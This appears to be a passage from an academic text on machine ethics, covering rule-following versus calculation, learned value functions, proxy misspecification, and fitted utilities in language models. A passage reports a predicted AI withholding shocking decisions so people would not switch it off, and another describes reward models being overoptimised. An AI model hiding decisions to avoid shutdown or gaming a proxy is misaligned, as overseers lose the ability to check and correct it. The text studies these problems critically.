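Consequentialism itself can justify following a rule instead of calculating. Suppose Edith refuses her insulin, and a rule tells the machine to call a nurse after two hours. Following the rule has an expected value of 10. A full calculation would find an act worth 12 on average, but calculating takes time. If the delay lowers that value by 3, to 9, the machine should follow the rule. If the delay lowers it by only 1, to 11, the machine should calculate.

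The machine has to estimate the 12 from similar cases, because it can't know the result for this case without doing the calculation. It also can't work out the ideal amount of thought for every decision, because it would first have to decide how long to spend working that out, so at some point a designer has to set a limit.

Rules take little computation to follow because a program can ignore most of the alternatives. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues, who built HERA, compared rule-based and utilitarian ways of judging plans. To check a plan against a list of forbidden acts, a program only has to read through the plan once. To show that the plan is permissible on utilitarian grounds, the program has to show that no other plan has a better outcome, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

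But someone has to find good rules first. If 20 yes-or-no facts can matter, a complete table of answers needs over a million entries. A designer can fill them in one at a time only if the machine's behaviour in one situation doesn't affect the value of its behaviour in another. Promises don't meet this condition, because people's trust in a machine depends partly on what it would do in other cases. Stenseke adds that relying on inherited rules requires "optimistic conservatism", since a rule that has worked well may still be worse than one nobody has tried.

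### Trading breadth for depth

Kanwal and colleagues, whose planner chose between ways of sanctioning users of a social network, treat this as a general problem of dividing up limited computation. In their model an agent chooses a breadth *b*, the number of individuals or groups it distinguishes plus the number of links between them. It also chooses a depth *H*, the number of steps it looks ahead. The cost may not exceed the agent's budget *B*:

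α*b* + β*bH*^*p* ≤ *B*

Here α is the computation needed to represent one item, β is the computation needed to follow it one step ahead, and *p*, which is at least 1, determines how steeply the computation rises with depth. Suppose α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 1,200. An agent can then look 11 steps ahead if it tracks 100 items, 5 steps if it tracks 200, and 2 steps if it tracks 400.

A planner can choose the wrong act if it doesn't look far enough ahead or doesn't distinguish finely enough between users. The short-sighted planner sanctioned the user who connected the two sides because it did not predict the resentment. A planner that looks much further ahead makes the same mistake if it groups the connecting user with the extremists, because it must then treat all three alike. In both cases, the loss compared with the ideal choice, or "regret", is about 0.32.

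The formula probably understates the problem, because it leaves out the search among plans. With two options at each step, there are 2,048 possible sequences of actions over 11 steps. If the agent has to follow every sequence, a budget of 1,200 lets it track 100 items for only 2 steps. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that planning may require comparing exponentially many sequences, but they set this aside to keep the trade-off simple.

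They then present ethical theories as strategies for agents with limited budgets:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Add up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Rule out some acts before searching |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Protect whoever has the strongest objection |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Act on dispositions learned earlier |
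| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Attend to close relationships |

This helps explain why a utilitarian might reason in different ways at different times. For example, a nurse in an emergency relies on training, while a health ministry adds up benefits across millions of people. The account is less convincing as a description of the theories themselves, because Kanwal and colleagues measure every strategy, even the deontological one, by how close it comes to the greatest discounted sum of welfare. A deontologist would refuse to kill a patient for his organs even with unlimited computing time, because the refusal is not a way to save computation.

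They suggest that people who share the same values may disagree only because they divide their resources differently. That may explain some disagreements, but not all, because the sum and maximin can favour different outcomes even when every number is known and nobody has to look ahead.

### Whether a machine that follows rules is a consequentialist

A utilitarian can use any of these shortcuts without changing the criterion of rightness. Under rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it follows the best rules, but on Hare's view an act that follows a good rule can still be wrong. It is less clear whether a machine that uses the shortcuts still implements consequentialism.

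Suppose HedonMed and a second machine both follow the rule of calling a nurse after two hours, and they behave identically until the hospital cuts its staff. Each call now takes a nurse away from an emergency. HedonMed calculates that the rule does harm and drops it. The second machine has the rule built in and goes on calling. HedonMed implements consequentialism, at least approximately, because the consequences determine which rules it keeps. The second machine is what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent. Its designers applied the theory, but the hospital continues to apply it only if someone checks the results and updates the rule.

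The theory can also imply that a machine should not calculate, even when calculation takes no time or resources. Suppose a familiar rule is worth 10, and the machine considers 100 other plans that are really worth nothing, but its estimates contain random errors, typically of about 3 units. There is only about a 4% chance that any estimate exceeds 10, so the machine nearly always follows the rule. If a faster machine considers a million such plans, its highest estimate will be about 15, so it will abandon the rule for a worthless plan and do worse than the slower machine. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It happens because the machine takes its estimates at face value. A machine could correct for the errors if it had a measure of how unreliable its estimates were, but without one it would do better to keep the rule.

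Other people's reactions are another reason not to calculate in every case. The captain who threatens to shoot two people unless a robot shoots one of them has nothing to gain from the threat if he knows that the robot never shoots anyone. A utilitarian designer who expects many such threats should therefore build a robot that refuses without calculating, even though it will sometimes let two people die when it could have saved one.

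None of this is inconsistent, since a theory can be true even if believing or applying it does harm. But such a theory can make a machine hard to supervise. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* predicts that HedonMed would consider how people will react to its advice and withhold any decision so shocking that they would switch it off. Withholding the decision may well have the best consequences, but the experts responsible for HedonMed could not then check whether it was an improvement or a mistake.

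## Value functions learned from data

A machine that drops a rule when the rule does harm needs a value function to detect the harm. Designers wrote this function by hand in the programs described so far, but a program can also learn it from human judgements. People can easily say that a toothache is better than a broken leg, even if they struggle to say how many points a toothache is worth. A program can collect thousands of such comparisons, look for a function that agrees with them, and apply it to cases that nobody has judged.

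### Learning from ranked pairs

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to learn a value function from data in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Their ETHICS dataset has sections on justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and utilitarianism. For the utilitarian section, paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. For example, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a capsule of laundry detergent. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000.

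A neural network learns to give each scenario *s* a number *U*(*s*). If *s*₁ is the more pleasant scenario in a pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If the network scores *s*₁ two points above *s*₂, the loss is 0.13. If it scores *s*₁ two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the network to reverse the order. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. The hard test contains examples selected to make superficial cues less useful.

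| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Averaging word meanings | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3, shown only a few examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

Some of the learned values were absurd. RoBERTa-large assigned a value of 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. A half-full cup scored 0.2, while a half-empty one scored −1.7. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than a severe car accident.

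Even a network that ranked every pair correctly would not measure how much better one scenario is than another. Nearly everyone would rather win $101,000 than $100,000, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart, although the extra money makes little difference to anyone's life. The gap between the scores reflects how predictable the ranking is. Discarding the disputed pairs made this worse, because disagreement is one of the few signs in such data that two scenarios are close. Hendrycks and colleagues appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result about utility, but their workers ranked outcomes rather than gambles. The data therefore support only an ordinal scale, which is not enough to calculate expected total wellbeing.

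The task also involves only one person at a time. It tests whether a model can estimate *u*, a person's wellbeing, and leaves out the aggregation rule *G*, so an egoist could get full marks.

### From ranked scenarios to human feedback

Researchers now mostly test large language models by describing a moral problem and asking for an answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025 and found that the field was doubling about every 14 months. The test cases were simple at first, but recent ones often include conflicts of values. Fifty-two papers compared models' answers with a reference standard such as human verdicts, and 28 tested whether a model answered similar or repeated questions consistently. Only one required a model to pick out the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of information; in the rest, a person had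 already prepared the case, as in Jeremy and HERA.

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to shape a language model's behaviour. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, usually with the same loss as in ETHICS. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The result maximises a learned function, but it need not be consequentialist. Raters judge answers rather than outcomes, so they can mark down an answer simply for containing a lie.

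Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that using human feedback to learn what people want only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide whose judgements count, how to collect them and how to combine them, even if the method seems to need no moral theory.

The loss formula fixes one of these choices, because it reflects how many people prefer each answer and not how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose ten people compare answers A and B. Six would be 1 unit better off with A, and four would be 5 units better off with B. A utilitarian would favour B, which is better in total by 20 − 6 = 14 units. But the loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.6, the share of people who prefer A, so the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than B.

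The judgements may also depend on wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful various requests were. Two pairs of requests differed only in wording, and the ratings differed significantly within one pair. This is weak evidence because the survey had so few people and pairs.

### Maximising a function that leaves something out

A learned value function will have errors, and a program that maximises it will tend to choose options that the function overrates. The optimiser's curse is this effect when the errors are random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a different fault, in which the function omits something people care about.

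In one model, the state of the world has several attributes, and true utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy function that depends on only some of the attributes, and changes the world to maximise it.

Suppose a video service affects its users' entertainment, *x*, and their sleep, *y*. Zero is an ordinary level of each, so both can be negative. Time is limited, so *x* + *y* cannot exceed 4. True utility is *U* = 2 − 2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*), so each extra unit of entertainment or sleep adds less utility than the one before. The service's program maximises entertainment alone.

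| Entertainment (the proxy) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −10 |
| True utility | 0.9 | **1.5** | 0.9 | −2.0 | −14.0 | −1,022.0 |

The program helps users at first because they are well rested and bored. After the second column, the loss of sleep outweighs each further gain in entertainment. True utility ends at −2.0 if sleep can't fall below −2, and at about −1,022 if sleep can fall to −10.

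Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Choose any level of utility, however low, and any omitted attribute. If that attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy brings true utility down to the chosen level or below it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- True utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
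- The proxy omits at least one attribute entirely.
- Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.
- For every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

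The last condition is necessary and sufficient for the result, and diminishing returns are one way to meet it. If true utility were *x* + *y*, the service could trade any amount of sleep for the same amount of entertainment, and utility would stay at 4.

The paper's illustration is milder than its theorem. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources mean the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A community that starts near 20 therefore loses about 6, and the loss is bounded because the resource limit also keeps every attribute from falling below −10.

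The theorem depends on the proxy omitting something entirely. Suppose the video service's proxy includes sleep but gives entertainment ten times too much weight, so the program maximises −10 × 2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*). It stops at about 3.7 units of entertainment and 0.3 of sleep, where true utility is 1.1, not far below the maximum of 1.5. A function learned from thousands of varied judgements is more likely to give sleep the wrong weight than to leave it out, so the theorem may be more relevant to short handwritten formulas, such as the rescue agent's.

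Later work supports the pattern in the table but not the unlimited fall. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model to stand in for people's true judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they selected a language model's answers, or trained the model, to score well on an imitation, the score from the first reward model rose and then fell. Larger imitations, and imitations trained on more data, gave better results. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues examined training that penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. They proved that if a proxy's errors are independent of true utility and extreme errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. If extreme errors are more common, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy score while true utility is no better than before training.

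Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change the attributes that the proxy omits, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. This is hard because the designer may not know what the proxy omits. The other is to let a person update the proxy regularly. The video service would switch its program off, or tell it to consider sleep, when both attributes reached 2. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, but the person has to recognise which attributes matter most at each stage. Regular updating fits Eckersley's case against giving a system one exact objective, although Eckersley objected because moral conditions conflict, whereas here the objective is incomplete.

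### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

A language model may also learn something like a value function that nobody intended it to have. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for one in 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B.

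Mazeika and colleagues asked each question about ten times with the two outcomes in each order, because some models keep answering A (or B) whichever outcome the letter stands for. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference. They support this interpretation by showing that a utility function fits the averaged data much better.

The fitted function gives each outcome *o* an average utility μ(*o*) and a variance σ²(*o*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

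*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Whether the models' choices fit some utility function is a separate question from whether that function is utilitarian or whether the model acts on it. The evidence for a fit is fairly good. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For GPT-4o, the fitted function correctly predicted 92% of the choices not used to fit it, compared with about 50% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a separate study by Seror, in which models made moral choices as if guided by a roughly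 stable utility function.

Ordering outcomes consistently is easier than assigning them consistent numerical values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether language models do the latter. If a model values one offer at $1,000 and another at $800, it should set $200 as the compensation for accepting the second instead of the first. The models' numerical judgements were not consistent in this way.

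### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to work out how a model trades one group's lives against another's. For each group *X*, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* of its members:

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. GPT-4o's choices also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium ran a similar experiment on newer models in October 2025, and *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* describes the original result as Nigerian lives being valued at roughly 20 times American ones.

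These ratios exaggerate small differences between countries if a model is not very sensitive to the number of lives saved. Suppose the curves for Japan and America have the same slope *a*, but Japan's is higher by 0.7. One Japanese life then equals e^(0.7/*a*) American lives, which is about 2 if *a* is 1 and about 10 if *a* is 0.3. A ratio of ten can therefore mean either that the model strongly favours one country, or that it slightly favours one and hardly distinguishes saving one person from saving ten.

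The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. An online critic writing as Nostalgebraist pointed out that the original question could be read as asking which piece of news is more welcome, not which people to save. The critic reworded each option to say who would die as well as who would be saved, so "600 Christians are saved" also stated that the 500 Muslims in the other option would die. For GPT-4o, the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4, though the model still favoured the same group in each pair. The new wording may have reduced the favouritism or drawn more attention to the numbers of people, and the ratios alone can't show which.

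Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to be about news, and that a model's utilities depend on how much it can reason before answering. The discussion of *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika saying that the rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned first. A commenter there also notes that "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" got very different values. Both terms refer to the same people, so a function of outcomes alone could not produce that difference.

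In another test, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle, a ranking of countries appeared again. This shows that forced choices can make a model appear to have a strong preference. But it does not prove that GPT-4o was indifferent, because training might have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one was available, even if it had a preference.

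Mazeika and colleagues had themselves tested the effect of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and asking "which would you select" instead of "which do you prefer". GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across these versions. This is compatible with the critics' results, because a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact can stay high while the much smaller gaps between countries change, and because none of the reworded questions specified who would die.

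The problem is not confined to questions about nationality. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions that described the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The category of advice changed in 32.4% of question groups, mostly to or from an uncertain answer and seldom to the opposite recommendation. Converting the probabilities to a standard form beforehand substantially reduced the effect. A designer could do this for probabilities, but there is no agreed standard form for describing people. *Framing Matters* (2026) notes that general remedies, such as asking a model to reason step by step, have so far helped only partly.

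### Whether the function is utilitarian

An agent can have a utility function without being utilitarian. For example, a machine could have one that maximises the number of goats in Texas. A utility function is utilitarian only if it adds up everyone's wellbeing, gives each individual equal weight and depends on nothing else.

On the published figures, GPT-4o's fitted utility function does not weigh lives equally, though the inequality is perhaps smaller than the original ratios suggest. It also does not add utility in proportion to the number of lives saved. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. A machine maximising expected utility on this curve would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100. Act utilitarianism favours the gamble because it saves 50.5 people on average.

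A single dilemma shows much less. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave their RoBERTa network a trolley case with three people on one track and one on the other, pulling the lever scored −4.6 and leaving it −7.9. This ranking matches the utilitarian verdict, but the same network also scored the end of humanity higher than a car accident. A fair test needs many cases, including some like the transplant, where the utilitarian verdict is unpopular.

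Studies that test many cases do not find language models to be consistently utilitarian. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction than the people did, even when acting would do more good. A follow-up found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. Anita Keshmirian and colleagues, also in 2025, gave six models dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others. All six found the harm more acceptable after discussing it in groups of two or three than when they answered alone. Under act utilitarianism, neither the form of the question nor the number of advisers changes which act is right.

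These studies let the models answer in their own way. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) instead assigned each model a theory (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics) and tested whether it could apply that theory consistently. The study used three fairly small models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The scenarios set truth against consequences, fairness against efficiency, and emotion against cold reasoning. For each scenario and theory, a model answered three versions of the question. With help from Google's Gemini model, the researchers translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked each pair for contradictions.

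The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%. The higher figures may overstate the inconsistency, because three answers make only three pairs, and if two agree and the third contradicts both, the rate is already 67%. The versions also varied the moral tension slightly, and for a utilitarian a small change in the facts can rightly change the verdict. Still, a model that contradicts itself about the same facts cannot be applying any one theory correctly. Larger models might do better, but this experiment does not test that.

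### Whether the model acts on it

All of these studies record a model's statements. Snoswell and colleagues argue that current models are far better at understanding moral concepts than at behaving accordingly. Only two of the 69 papers in their survey placed a model in a setting where its choices affected what happened next.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models named that option more than 60% of the time, which shows that the utilities predict more than choices between A and B. But the models only said what they would do, and a machine that maximised its utility would name the top option every time.

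Another of their experiments shows that changing a model's stated preferences need not make its other answers follow them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger Llama model played six Americans per question with profiles drawn from census data. On new questions, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which it named its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. (The "citizens" were also a language model's guesses about how people would vote, so the 90.6% measures agreement with another model.)

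A better test of whether a model acts as a consequentialist would keep the wording fixed and change the consequences, as happened when staff cuts changed the effects of HedonMed's rule about calling a nurse. A model that kept following such a rule after the rule began to do harm would fail, however well the model scored on written dilemmas.
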